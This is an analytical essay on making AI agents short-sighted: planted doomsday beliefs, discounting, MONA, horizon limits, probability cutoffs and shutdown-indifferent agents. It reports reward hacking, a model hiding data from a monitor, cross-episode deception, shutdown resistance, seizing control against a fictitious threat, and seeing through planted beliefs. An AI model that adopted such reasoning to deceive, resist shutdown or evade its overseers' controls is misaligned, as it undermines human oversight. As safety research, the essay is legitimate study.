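Even the utility change would not make an AI short-sighted for long. Once the date has passed, the AI knows the world has survived, and all utility differences in that world are 999 times smaller than they used to be. Shrinking them all equally doesn't change which action is best, so the AI plans for the long term like any other. If developers had used a multiplier of zero, the AI would care only about the tiny chance that its observations are wrong and the world hasn't survived. Armstrong recommends giving the AI a sensible new goal soon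 after the event.

A discount factor doesn't have this weakness, because an agent applies it to how far an outcome is from the present. An agent with a daily discount factor b of 0.8 is as impatient the day after the predicted end as it was the day before.

### Designs that cut off the future

Developers can give later outcomes no weight at all, which avoids having to choose a discount factor for every possible stake. If b is 0, the formula for the long-term stake gives zero however large L is. The best-tested design of this kind is *MONA*, which adds a far-sighted overseer's approval to the immediate reward.

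*MONA* includes a theorem that its agent, when choosing an action, has an incentive to influence its current reward and the overseer's approval, but not any later state or reward. The agent may therefore still manipulate the overseer to win approval for the current step. An ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to influence later states and rewards as well.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests and for a program that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on separate, more demanding tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training but wrote better programs.

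In two further experiments, MONA also prevented behavior that models learned with ordinary training. A model reviewing loan applications learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its notes, where a monitor couldn't detect it, and then used it to make the decision. An agent in a simple grid world learned to block a camera so that it could score twice.

MONA can't prevent bad behaviour that earns its reward in a single step, such as flattering a user. If the overseer's approval depends on how the agent's actions turn out, the agent can again learn to plan for later rewards. The agent also won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, which is one reason the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. Although training no longer encourages multi-step schemes, a model with a lasting character of its own might still pursue them. *An Approach to Technical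 AGI Safety and Security* warns that a naive version of short-sighted training could produce agents that cannot plan for the long term at all, even though many users would want them to.

Holtman proposes a more flexible design that looks N steps ahead. The agent learns a model of the world, which developers try to make as accurate as possible. At each step, the agent uses this model to build a separate planning model in which time stops after N steps. It chooses the best action in the planning model and takes that action in the real world.

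This comes close to what the doomsday proposal was meant to achieve. The agent plans as if nothing happened after N steps, but it doesn't believe this, so evidence that the world will last longer can't change its horizon. The horizon also moves forward with the agent. If N is 10, the agent plans up to step 10 at first and up to step 15 five steps later, whereas an agent that believes in a fixed doomsday date has fewer steps left to plan for as the date approaches.

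The moving horizon still allows some kinds of long-term growth. The agent never makes an investment that yields returns only after N steps, but it may make one that recovers the resources it used in eight steps and keeps yielding returns for years. A series of such investments could make the agent very powerful even if it never planned to become so.

The forum post *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* also objects that nobody knows how to set a fixed time horizon N. If N is too small, the agent can't do its work, and if it is too large, a dangerous plan may fit within it. The post adds that setting b to 0 isn't a reliable definition of myopia either, given the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

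Holtman warns that such safety mechanisms can reduce the risk of a disaster but can't provably eliminate it. The agent's learned model of the world may wrongly predict that a harmful action is harmless, or the agent may do damage while trying random actions to learn. It may also tamper with its own hardware. For example, suppose a sensor counts the paperclips the agent makes and sends the number to its computer. If the agent could change that number to 10^10000, even a 1% chance of success would make tampering very attractive. A short horizon doesn't remove this incentive if the agent can finish tampering within N steps.

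The design also requires a planning model that developers can cut short. Holtman suggests building it from systems that already plan with a learned model of the world. He notes that training the same behaviour into other systems could take impractically long. Today's language models have no separate planning model of this kind.

Other researchers have tried to make agents indifferent to how long they run, without making them care less about later rewards. Thorstad discusses work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button made the game longer. They rewarded the agents for making each possible game length equally likely and for collecting as many coins as they could in whatever time they had. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

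Thorstad objects that this makes agents pass up benefits they could easily have had. If a short game yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100, an ordinary agent always presses the button and gets 100. An indifferent agent presses it half the time and averages about 50. The loss grows without limit as the long game becomes more valuable. Within a game of a given length, the indifferent agent will still give up one coin now for two later, so it isn't short-sighted.

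### Trades between time steps

Setting b to 0 may not be enough to block the argument if an agent reasons about other agents like itself. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives 1 point now and takes away 10 in the next episode. A short-sighted agent seems better off pressing it, but would prefer that the agent in the previous episode hadn't, because that press takes 10 points away from it now. Each agent gets −9 if they all press the button and 0 if they all refrain, so they would all benefit from a deal in which each refrains only if the one before it did.

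The agents can't meet to make this deal, but they may not need to. They all reason in the same way and know it, so each may treat its own choice as a sign of what its predecessor chose, which is called superrationality. Suppose an agent assigns probability q to its predecessor having made the same choice. It expects 1 − 10q points if it presses and −10(1 − q) if it refrains, so it refrains whenever q is above 0.55. By refraining, it gives up a point and leaves its successor 10 points better off, even though it doesn't care about its successor.

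An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its action can cause, so it presses the button anyway. Nothing it does now can change its predecessor's choice. Whether a b of 0 produces short-sighted behaviour therefore depends on how the agent makes decisions. A doomsday belief wouldn't make a superrational agent short-sighted, because the benefit the agent hopes for comes from an episode that has already happened.

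*Open Problems with Myopia* applies this to deception. Training may greatly change an AI that fails to deceive its trainers. Each version of the AI might reason that it exists only because earlier versions were deceptive, and that it should also be deceptive so that the next version will exist.

A related problem involves two buttons. One gives the present agent 1 point and ends the game. The other takes 1 point from it but gives the previous episode's agent 10. The present agent may do better to press the second button if it suspects that it is only a simulation, which its predecessor is running to decide whether to let it exist. If it is sure that it already exists, it would seem to do best by ending the game.

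The post's suggested remedy is a "dumb decision theory". An agent with this theory would always betray copies of itself, try to cheat on deals of this kind and never wonder whether it was in a simulation. One commenter compared this to wrestlers holding a crocodile's jaws shut, which works because the muscles that open them are much weaker than those that close them. The commenter doubted that giving an AI such a theory would be any easier than giving it good values.

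Even a perfectly short-sighted agent can have a bad goal. An agent might care only about the present episode and want only to leave the button alone. It would never press the button, so it would look just like a far-sighted agent avoiding a later loss. According to the post, goals this convenient for deception are unlikely to arise in training because they are more complicated than most goals that would perform as well.

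### Would the agent stay short-sighted?

An agent with a constant discount factor keeps to its plans, so it has no reason of its own to change that factor. It prefers any successor it builds to have the same factor.

But the agent may not be willing to give up much to make its successor impatient. Suppose an agent with a b of 0.8 a day can easily build a successor that works well for 20 days and then turns to some long-term project of no value to the agent. Everything the agent could lose after those 20 days is worth less than 6% of one day's value to it now. If making the successor reliably impatient would mean giving up more than that, the agent builds the easier one.

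An agent with a b of 0 doesn't care what its successor values tomorrow, so it won't give up anything today to shape those values. It would accept 1 point today to build a successor that plans for the next thousand years.

The agent with a moving horizon can disagree with its later self. Suppose N is 10, and at step 5 the agent will be able to give up 1 unit at step 6 for 100 units at step 12. At step 5 it will want to make this trade, because step 12 will be within its horizon. At step 0, however, it plans only up to step 10, so it counts the loss but not the gain and would prevent the trade if it could. At step 0 it also has no preference about what its later self does after step 10.

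Even a sufficiently intelligent agent has no reason to remove its short horizon to gain more reward, because its planning model contains nothing after step N, so a longer horizon has no value there. Holtman answers a similar objection about devices that switch an agent off in an emergency. He replies that the agent in the real world is distinct from the one in the planning model, and that only the one in the planning model is trying to maximise the reward.

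An agent with a limited horizon could still build something without one. Holtman points out that an agent may build a second, more capable agent to help it earn reward. The first agent would have no reason to give the helper the safety devices it has itself, since they wouldn't increase its reward. Likewise, a helper built to be useful for the next N steps could keep pursuing its goal long after those steps are over. Holtman describes the general problem of stopping such helpers in an emergency as unsolved.

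*Open Problems with Myopia* therefore requires that an agent with a dumb decision theory never turn itself into another kind of agent or create one. Causal decision theory meets most of the post's other requirements but fails this one. Agents that can make deals with their copies do better in many situations, so an agent that follows causal decision theory has a reason to become one.

A later commenter on the post is more optimistic about current training methods, which reward individual actions. In suitable training environments, these methods should teach reward-seeking agents to betray one another instead of cooperating across episodes. Selecting whole agents, for example by copying the most successful ones, could instead encourage cooperation. But the commenter thinks it is hard to guarantee that an agent won't modify itself, because its long-term values seem likely to prevail if it reasons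 for long enough.

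## Capping utility or ignoring small probabilities

Discounting and short horizons give an outcome less weight because it comes late. An agent could instead limit how much an unlikely outcome counts, whenever it comes. This would greatly affect a doomsday believer, whose long-term plans all depend on the same unlikely event, the world's survival.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. He then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each looks like a good deal. The person accepts 50,000 swaps and dies that night, having held a ticket with less than one chance in 10^21 of giving 10^50,000 years of life.

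Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking gambles has one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, preferring any chance of winning, however small, to any sure thing if the prize is large enough. It may be timid, meaning that sometimes no increase in a prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability. Or it may rank A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

An expected-utility maximiser whose utility has no upper limit is reckless, so developers who rely on a doomsday belief would prefer a timid agent.

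### A ceiling on utility

Suppose an agent's utility always lies between 0 and 1. Its long-term stake L then can't exceed 1. If the near-term stake s is 0.001, the threshold s/L is at least 0.001, so an agent that gives survival a probability p below this always takes the near-term action. Finding a more ambitious plan can't change that, but finding one that sacrifices less near-term utility might. If the plan sacrifices only a millionth of the range of utility, the threshold can be as low as one in a million. If it sacrifices nothing, p cancels, as it does when utility has no ceiling.

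How soon utility levels off also matters. Suppose an AI's utility from n paperclips is n/(n + c), which reaches one half when n equals c and approaches 1 as n grows. The AI can either make 1,000 paperclips before the predicted end or spend the time on a plan that brings its utility close to 1 if the world survives. If c is a million, 1,000 paperclips are worth about 0.001, and the AI makes them if it gives survival less than about one chance in a thousand. If c is a trillion, they are worth about a billionth, and the AI chooses the long-term plan unless it gives survival less than about one chance in a billion. Developers who don't know an AI's goals also won't know how soon its utility levels off.

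Utility needs a floor as well as a ceiling, because if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad, preventing a terrible enough future could justify any sacrifice at any positive probability p. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a floor, because extra years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad as they add up.

A ceiling on utility also makes the value of an action depend on things the agent can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas describe a Utopia whose historians can't rule out that somebody forged the records of its happy past. If the records are true, the world is already close to the ceiling, and even a benefit to everybody alive adds almost nothing. It may then be better to choose an action that helps a few people only if the past was terrible, even though that is unlikely. Similarly, a doomsday belief can easily make an AI short-sighted if it expects surviving worlds to be nearly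 perfect without its help, because it has little to gain in them. It has more to gain if it expects those worlds to go badly without its help.

In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require bounded utility, but finds the ethical implications of bounded utility troubling. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, a coin toss gives you 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If 10^10 happy years already brings your utility close enough to its upper bound, you should refuse to raise the prize to 10^80 years in exchange for one more second of misery on tails. This is a reason to doubt that people ought to have bounded utility, but training might still produce an AI that has it.

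### Ignoring small probabilities

Another way to avoid recklessness is to treat any probability below some cutoff as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in the early eighteenth century in response to the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected prize, so the total is infinite, but few people would pay much to play.

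Kosonen describes several proposed cutoffs. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die in the next day, a risk that reasonable people usually ignore. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Among recent philosophers, Monton argues that we ought to ignore very small probabilities and suggests a cutoff of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks people can reasonably differ. Smith argues that we may ignore them but don't have to. With Buffon's cutoff the St Petersburg game is worth about $13, and with Monton's about $50.

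A cutoff also protects against Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the "Seventh Dimension" if you hand over a little money. You don't believe it, but if your utility has no limit, the stranger can keep raising the offer until paying has the higher expected utility. With a cutoff, you can ignore the offer however large it gets.

A doomsday believer could ignore the chance of its own survival in the same way. If an AI uses Buffon's cutoff and gives survival one chance in 100,000, it won't give up even 1 unit now for any long-term gain. With Condorcet's cutoff, the same AI would still count that chance, and with Monton's it would have to be far more certain of the end before ignoring it. Smith's cutoff may not help, because according to Kosonen it might not apply to gambles with finitely many outcomes, and a simple bet on whether the world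 survives has only two.

If the danger is spread over time, a cutoff limits how far ahead the agent plans. An agent that is sure of a 50% daily hazard has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of surviving 13 days and about a 1 in 16,000 chance of surviving 14, so with Buffon's cutoff it ignores everything from day 14 onwards. This limit depends on the agent being sure of the hazard. If it has 0.1% credence that the daily hazard is only 0.01%, its chance of surviving 1,000 days is about 1 in 1,100, well above the cutoff.

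Kosonen argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that people who ignore probabilities below some cutoff can still accept longtermism. The doomsday believer is an exception because the probability they assign to survival is below the cutoff.

Even then, the agent becomes short-sighted only if it cares about the near term. Once the AI that cares only about stamps in a hundred years ignores the possibility of survival, all of its plans are worth zero, so it is indifferent between them and doesn't start to want stamps today. If it worked hard only to gain influence later, it no longer has a reason to work hard, but it has no reason to stop either. Its behaviour depends on how it breaks ties, and it might carry on with its old long-term plan out of habit.

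### Problems with a cutoff

The effect of a cutoff can depend on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities. Suppose an AI ignores probabilities below 0.0005 and gives survival a probability of 0.001. If it treats survival as one outcome, it takes survival into account. But if it distinguishes between worlds where the astronomers miscalculated (0.0004), worlds where somebody lied (0.0004) and worlds where something else prevented the end (0.0002), it ignores all three. Beckstead and Thomas add that if an agent divides every possibility finely enough, all of them fall below the cutoff, and the agent can't ignore everything.

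Kosonen considers grouping together all outcomes that the agent values equally. The AI would then take survival into account if it expected the same number of stamps in each kind of surviving world. If the numbers differed even slightly, it would treat those worlds as separate outcomes again.

A simple cutoff also makes an agent indifferent between nothing and a free lottery ticket with a tiny chance of winning. Kosonen shows that using the ignored outcomes to break ties isn't enough to fix the cutoff, because the agent can still prefer a worse gamble. Suppose the cutoff is 3%, and a gamble gives a 49% chance of $10, a 2% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. A second gamble is the same except that it pays $10 in half of the cases where the first pays $100, so it gives a 50% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of $100. The agent ignores the $100 prize in both gambles and rescales the remaining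 probabilities to sum to 1. It values the first gamble at 0.49/0.98 × $10 = $5 and the second at 0.50/0.99 × $10, or about $5.05, so it prefers the second, which is worse.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a more defensible way to ignore small probabilities, called tail discounting. The agent ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores both extremes, except to break ties. Dividing survival into smaller cases doesn't make it count for less, because the agent considers the total probability of outcomes at least that good. The agent won't give up anything in the near term for its long-term plan if the worlds where the plan succeeds are the best ones and their total probability is below the cutoff.

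An agent that ignores probabilities below some cutoff may still use them to break ties. If two actions have the same near-term value, it chooses the one that would be better if the world survives. It therefore keeps a password that might be useful next year. For an AI that cares only about the long term, all actions tie in near-term value, so it makes exactly the plans it would have made without a cutoff. The tie-breaking rule makes the cutoff more reasonable, but less useful for making an agent short-sighted.

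An agent with a cutoff can also lose out over a series of choices. Suppose its cutoff is 0.001 and it gives survival a probability of 0.0015. It owns a ticket that gives it a project if a coin lands heads, and the project will produce a million units if the world survives. Before the toss, the chance of getting the million is 0.00075, so the agent ignores it. It gives up 1 unit to exchange the ticket for one that yields 500 units on heads.

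If the coin lands tails, the agent has lost 1 unit for nothing. If it lands heads, the project has a 0.0015 chance of paying off, which is above the cutoff. The project is now worth 1,500 units to the agent, so it pays another unit to exchange the 500 for the project. It has paid 2 units to end up with what it would have had anyway.

The agent loses because it violates the Independence axiom, which requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when both are mixed with the same third gamble. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson finds arguments of this kind for Independence compelling. The agent could avoid the second payment by planning before the toss and sticking to the plan, but it would then have to refuse a project it values at three times the 500 units. Kosonen considers it irrational even to commit to such a choice.

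A cutoff would also make an AI's behaviour change abruptly, with almost no warning for developers who relied on the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.001 and an AI gives survival a probability of 0.0009. It then makes an observation that is 1.2 times as likely if the world continues as if it ends, which raises the probability to 0.00108. The value the AI places on a long-term gain of a million units jumps from zero to 1,080 units.

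### Taking risk into account

Some people prefer a safe option to a gamble with a slightly higher expected utility. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew, 2022) gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species, while at another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected utility, but choosing the first seems reasonable.

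The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility theory to allow for such choices. An agent has a risk function R, which turns probabilities into weights and rises continuously from R(0) = 0 to R(1) = 1. The agent takes the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by R of the chance of doing at least that well. For three outcomes with utilities u₁ < u₂ < u₃ and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the total is

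u₁ + R(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

If R(x) is x, this is ordinary expected utility. If R(x) is x², Sheila's even chance of 100 species gets a weight of 0.25, which makes it worth 25, so she prefers the certain 49.

A doomsday believer can choose between s units for certain and a long-term action that yields L units if the world survives and nothing otherwise. The long-term action is worth R(p) × L, so the agent takes it if R(p) is above s/L. The table shows how many times larger than s the gain L has to be for an expected-utility maximiser, a risk-averse agent and a risk-seeking agent to take the long-term action.

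| Survival probability | R(p) = p | R(p) = p² | R(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 3.2 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 million | 32 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million | 1 trillion | 1,000 |

Risk aversion can therefore greatly strengthen the effect of a doomsday belief. But R(p) is positive whenever p is, and Beckstead and Thomas point out that the agent is still reckless unless its utility has a ceiling. If the long-term action requires no sacrifice, R(p) cancels just as p did.

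R(p) may not cancel if the plans are gambles. Suppose R(x) is (x + x²)/2, and the agent can choose between 49 units for certain in a surviving world and a 50% chance of 100 units there. If the agent is sure the world will survive, the safe plan is worth 49 and the gamble 37.5. At p = 0.001, the safe plan is worth about 0.0245 and the gamble about 0.0250, so the doomsday belief makes the agent choose the riskier long-term plan.

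Risk aversion also makes an agent more willing to guard against some unlikely disasters. Suppose an AI thinks a surviving world could be worse than no world, and it can give up some utility now to prevent this. With R(x) = x² and p = 0.001, the disaster has a weight of 1 − 0.999², or about 0.002, which is twice its probability. An expected-utility maximiser would prevent the disaster only if the loss were more than 1,000 times the utility given up, but the risk-averse AI would do so if it were more than about 500 times.

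In Pettigrew's example, a long happy future is a thousand times as likely as a long miserable one, and the miserable future is as bad as the happy one is good. He argues that a moderately risk-averse donor, who gives extra weight to bad outcomes, should still prefer a charity that works towards a painless end for humanity to one that works towards a long happy future.

### Agents that ignore how long they will last

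*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents whose choices don't depend on how long they expect to run. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of time steps before the agent shuts down. Thornley's agents have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. For example, an agent might prefer making five paperclips in two steps to making four in two steps, but have no preference between either option and making a million in ten steps. In Thornley's sense, having no preference means choosing at random.

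In practice, almost any action leaves some chance of each length. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent calculates the expected utility of an action separately for each length and adds up the results, ignoring how likely each length is.

Suppose an agent can either earn its user $1 in the first step, or invest and earn nothing in the first step and $3 in the second. If it shuts down after one step, taking the $1 yields $1 and investing yields $0. If it shuts down after two steps, taking the $1 still yields $1 and investing yields $3. The agent adds each action's totals across the two cases, getting $2 for taking the $1 and $3 for investing, so it invests.

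Now suppose developers convince the agent that it has only one chance in a thousand of reaching the second step. An expected-utility maximiser would take the $1, because investing it has an expected value of only $0.003. Thornley's agent still invests, because it ignores the chance of reaching the second step. It gives up $1 now for $3 later, so it isn't short-sighted.

Both lengths have equal weight in the calculation, but developers could choose other weights during training. If they gave the two-step length a thousandth of the one-step length's weight, the totals would be 1.001 and 0.003, and the agent would take the $1 whatever it believed about its chances. This would make the agent short-sighted by changing its values, so its beliefs could still be accurate, which Thornley considers an advantage for reasons similar to Armstrong's.

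The design is meant to stop agents from resisting shutdown, which is also one reason researchers want myopia. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips will make one in the first step and, if it is still running, two in the second. It has a 10% chance of reaching the second step. It could raise that chance to 90% by resisting shutdown, but it would have to give up the first paperclip. An expected-utility maximiser resists, because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it does and 1.2 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent compares the two actions separately for each number of steps it might run. If it doesn't resist, it makes one paperclip instead of none in a one-step run, and three instead of two in a two-step run. It therefore allows the shutdown, even though it is willing to plan ahead.

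The same indifference can make the agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, the agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Stealing raises the chance of shutdown from 1% to 99%, but the agent steals anyway, because stealing leaves it with an extra dollar whether or not it is shut down. Thornley replies that developers can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

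The agent does take the $1 if it gives zero probability to reaching the second step, because it then leaves that length out of its sum. Thornley expects competent agents to avoid assigning zero probability like this.

A belief that the whole world will end may also affect the agent more than a belief that it will be shut down. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so that the agent still tries to avoid accidents such as being hit by a car. If an asteroid destroys everything before any signal arrives, the agent's trajectory counts as one in which the signal never comes. That trajectory has the same length as one in which the world survives and the signal never comes, so the agent weighs the two by their probabilities. The usual calculation with p then applies, unless developers make the end of the world count as a shutdown.

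## What a near-certain end does change

The calculation with p assumes that the agent can neither prevent the end nor investigate it, but a capable AI that believed an asteroid was approaching might think it could do both. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two incentives involved. A fact has value of information if an agent could do better by learning it before choosing. For example, a program that predicts students' grades benefits from knowing which school they went to. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over anything it can gain by influencing. A program that earns clicks by recommending posts, for instance, may benefit from changing its users' opinions. The AI may gain by learning the asteroid's orbit even if nobody can deflect it, and by changing the orbit if somebody can.

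### Preventing the end

Let W be how much more the agent values the world continuing than ending. An action that raises the survival probability from p to p + d adds d × W to expected utility, whatever the value of p. If W is a million, raising the probability from 0.01% to 0.02% adds 100 units, the same as raising it from 50% to 50.01%.

A doomsday belief therefore reduces the value of preparing for the future but not the value of saving it. Suppose the surviving future is worth 1,000,000 units, and the agent can either make it better by 100,000 units or raise the chance of survival, p, by 0.0001. At p = 0.5, the improvement is worth 50,000 units and the added chance of survival is worth 100. At p = 0.0001, the improvement is worth only 10, while the added chance is still worth 100. An agent that gives up its ordinary long-term projects may therefore be doing so to work on stopping the asteroid.

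The agent may also be willing to use up nearly everything it has saved. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, describe a "dead-anyway" effect in what people will pay for their own safety. Someone who will probably die has little use for leftover money, so a person with a fatal disease may rationally spend almost all of it on a small chance of a cure. In Russian roulette, a player should pay more to go from four bullets to three than from one to none, although people tend to feel the opposite. If money is worthless to the dead and its value to the living is proportional to the amount, the player should pay up to a third of their wealth to remove one of four bullets, but only up to a sixth to remove the only bullet.

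By the same reasoning, an agent should sacrifice up to a share d/(p + d) of the surviving future's value to raise the chance of survival from p to p + d. If d is 0.0001, this share is 0.02% when p is 0.5 and 50% when p is 0.0001. Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, point out that the dead-anyway argument assumes people can't buy annuities or life insurance. That assumption is safe here because nobody can insure against an event that would also destroy the insurer.

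Developers might welcome an AI this determined to stop a real asteroid. But if they invented the asteroid, the AI has a strong reason to divert resources or override people to prevent an impact that was never going to happen. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 gains about 49 units by removing a 1% risk of shutdown per step. If the risk were instead a 50% chance per step that the world ends, and the AI thought it could remove that risk by taking control, it would gain about 97 units by the same formulas. A stronger belief in doom would therefore make this AI accept greater losses in a fight for control.

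Developers could also tell the AI that nothing can stop the asteroid, but the AI would have to be extremely sure of this too. With W at a million, it will give up 1 unit for any action that raises the chance of survival by more than one in a million. No action can do that if the AI thinks the chance of survival is at most one in ten million whatever it does. But some action still might if the AI's estimate of one in ten million assumes that everyone carries on as they are.

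An agent could also want the world to end. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies idealised agents for which death is equivalent to a reward of zero forever. It proves that such an agent, if it knows its environment, avoids certain death when its rewards are never negative and seeks it when they are all negative. Similarly, an AI for which W is negative would gain by making the end more likely. Developers who don't know an AI's goals won't know whether W is positive or negative.

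A false belief and the equivalent change in utilities also have different effects once the AI can affect whether the world ends. A false belief leaves W as it was. *Utility vs Probability* explains that the effect of changing the utilities depends on the zero point developers use to rescale them. They can choose it so that the AI expects survival and the end to be equally good, which gives it no reason to bring about either. But this balance depends on the AI's own probability estimates, so news can upset it. For example, if the AI learns that someone it dislikes has bet on survival, it may start to prefer the end.

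### Checking whether the end is coming

At a survival probability of one in ten million, an agent takes 1 unit now (s) over a million units in a surviving world (L), which are worth only 0.1 to it. Now suppose it can learn the truth before choosing. It will almost certainly learn that the end is coming, and take the 1 unit as before. With probability p, it will learn that the world survives, and take the million units instead of the 1. The expected gain from checking is therefore

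p × (L − s) = 0.0000001 × 999,999 ≈ 0.1

The agent would give up about 0.1 units to check a belief that it holds with 99.99999% certainty. The check doesn't have to be very reliable. If it is always right about a surviving world but wrong about 5% of doomed ones, the agent will sometimes lose its 1 unit for nothing. The average loss is 0.05 units, so the check is still worth about 0.05. If a thousand separate choices like this one depend on the same answer, a perfect check is worth about 100 units.

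If p is above the threshold of one in a million, the agent takes the long-term action anyway. Checking could then spare it a pointless sacrifice, which is worth (1 − p) × s. The value of checking is highest at the threshold, at almost 1 unit. So developers who make the AI just certain enough to give up its long-term plan also give it nearly the strongest possible reason to investigate.

When checking takes no time or resources, an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by checking. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out I. J. Good's proof of this and reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s. The agent can always ignore the result and act as it would have anyway, so its best action given any result is at least as good as its original choice, and strictly better if the result gives it a reason to change its mind.

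Information that could not change an agent's choice is worth nothing to it. An AI that cares only about stamps in a hundred years will carry out the same plan whether or not the end is likely, so it has no reason to check whether the end is coming. Neither does an AI that cares only about the next few weeks. Agents that care about both the near term and the long term do have a reason to check, because a belief in doomsday can make them short-sighted.

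The proof also assumes that the agent trusts its own future reasoning. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to insert a "mindworm" that will make the prisoner conclude the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, so the prisoner is better off not looking at the result. Similarly, an AI that expects its developers to alter its conclusions may see little value in gathering evidence.

Checking whether the world will end also must not ruin the agent's options. Skyrms describes an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Similarly, waiting for the predicted date is the surest way to test a doomsday prediction, but by then it may be too late to start the long-term plan.

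### Planning for worlds in which the developers lied

An agent that plans for worlds that survive has to consider why they survived. Suppose an AI thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that its developers made up the asteroid, in which case the world survives. If the asteroid is real, there is one chance in a million that it misses. The total probability of survival is then about 0.000101, of which 0.0001 comes from worlds where the asteroid was made up. So although the AI is 99.99% sure that its developers are telling the truth, about 99% of the weight in its long-term plans falls on worlds in which they lied.

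Making the asteroid look deadlier makes this worse. If a real asteroid had a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing, lies would account for only about 9% of the surviving worlds. More alarming orbital data would make the AI more certain of the end, but also make its remaining plans depend more on the developers having lied.

This matters if developers want the AI to believe a promise. Suppose they offer it 100 units next year if it reveals its real goals now. The AI thinks honest developers would keep this promise 90% of the time, and developers who had invented the asteroid would keep it 10% of the time. Averaged over the worlds that survive, the promise is worth about 83 units if a real asteroid has one chance in 1,000 of missing, but only about 11 if it has one chance in a million. The AI then multiplies either figure by p.

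AIs already have reasons for such distrust. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes that people routinely lie to AIs when testing them, and that developers have extensive control over what AIs see and believe. An AI offered a deal might therefore suspect that someone has manipulated its assessment of the situation. The paper proposes that companies publish a policy on when they intend to be honest with AIs. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* adds that deceiving AIs in certain ways may be morally wrong if their interests matter, which could give companies another reason to keep their promises. A company could perhaps exempt short tests from such a policy, but an AI that discovered the company had given it a doomsday belief meant to last for months would have good reason to doubt the rest of the policy.

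People also publicly discuss planting beliefs in AIs. The talk *Deluding AIs* suggests giving an AI false information about how to make weapons, or making it believe that a very powerful AI is monitoring everything it does. An AI that knows of such ideas should assign a non-negligible probability to having a planted belief itself, even if it can't detect one.

Suspecting that the report of the asteroid is false could sometimes make an AI more cautious, because other things it has learned may also be false, including facts that an ambitious plan would depend on. A plan with ten steps, each resting on a belief that is 90% likely to be true, has about a 35% chance of working if the beliefs are independent. But the AI would have the same reason to doubt what its developers have told it about their good intentions.

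### How a belief about being simulated differs

Some proposals rely on what an AI believes about its situation but still leave it a future to plan for. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) suggests that if humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values, it should later run many convincing simulations of societies about to build powerful AI. If an AI takes over a simulated world but lets the people there live freely, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI in our world that thinks it may be in such a simulation then has a reason to spare us.

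If the AI is not in a simulation, it gives up one planet, the Earth, by sparing humanity. An AI that values each planet equally and gives probability q to being in such a simulation therefore spares us if 10q is greater than 1 − q, or q is above one in eleven. Matolcsi's simulation belief can lead the AI to spare us at a probability of about 9% because it adds a reward for the behaviour people want, whereas a doomsday belief may need a certainty of 99.9999% or more to block a long-term plan.

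Nate Soares has objected that we have no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans. Matolcsi replies that a civilisation descended from humans is an obvious candidate to run the simulations, and that publishing the proposal is evidence that somebody would want to reward such kindness.

The proposal also discourages the AI from checking whether its world is real. To earn the planets, the AI has to bind itself permanently not to harm humans before it is clever enough to tell, and it loses them if it puts effort into testing first. Once bound, it can conclude that it was in the real world all along without becoming dangerous to the people on Earth. An agent that believes in doomsday, by contrast, expects no reward for not checking, and nothing it decides because of that belief has to last beyond the predicted date.

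Habdank's Simulation Theology relies instead on the threat that harming humanity could end the simulation and the AI with it. Habdank says the belief doesn't have to be true to be effective, and proposes testing whether it reduces deception. He acknowledges that a superintelligent AI might reject it in favour of a simpler explanation.

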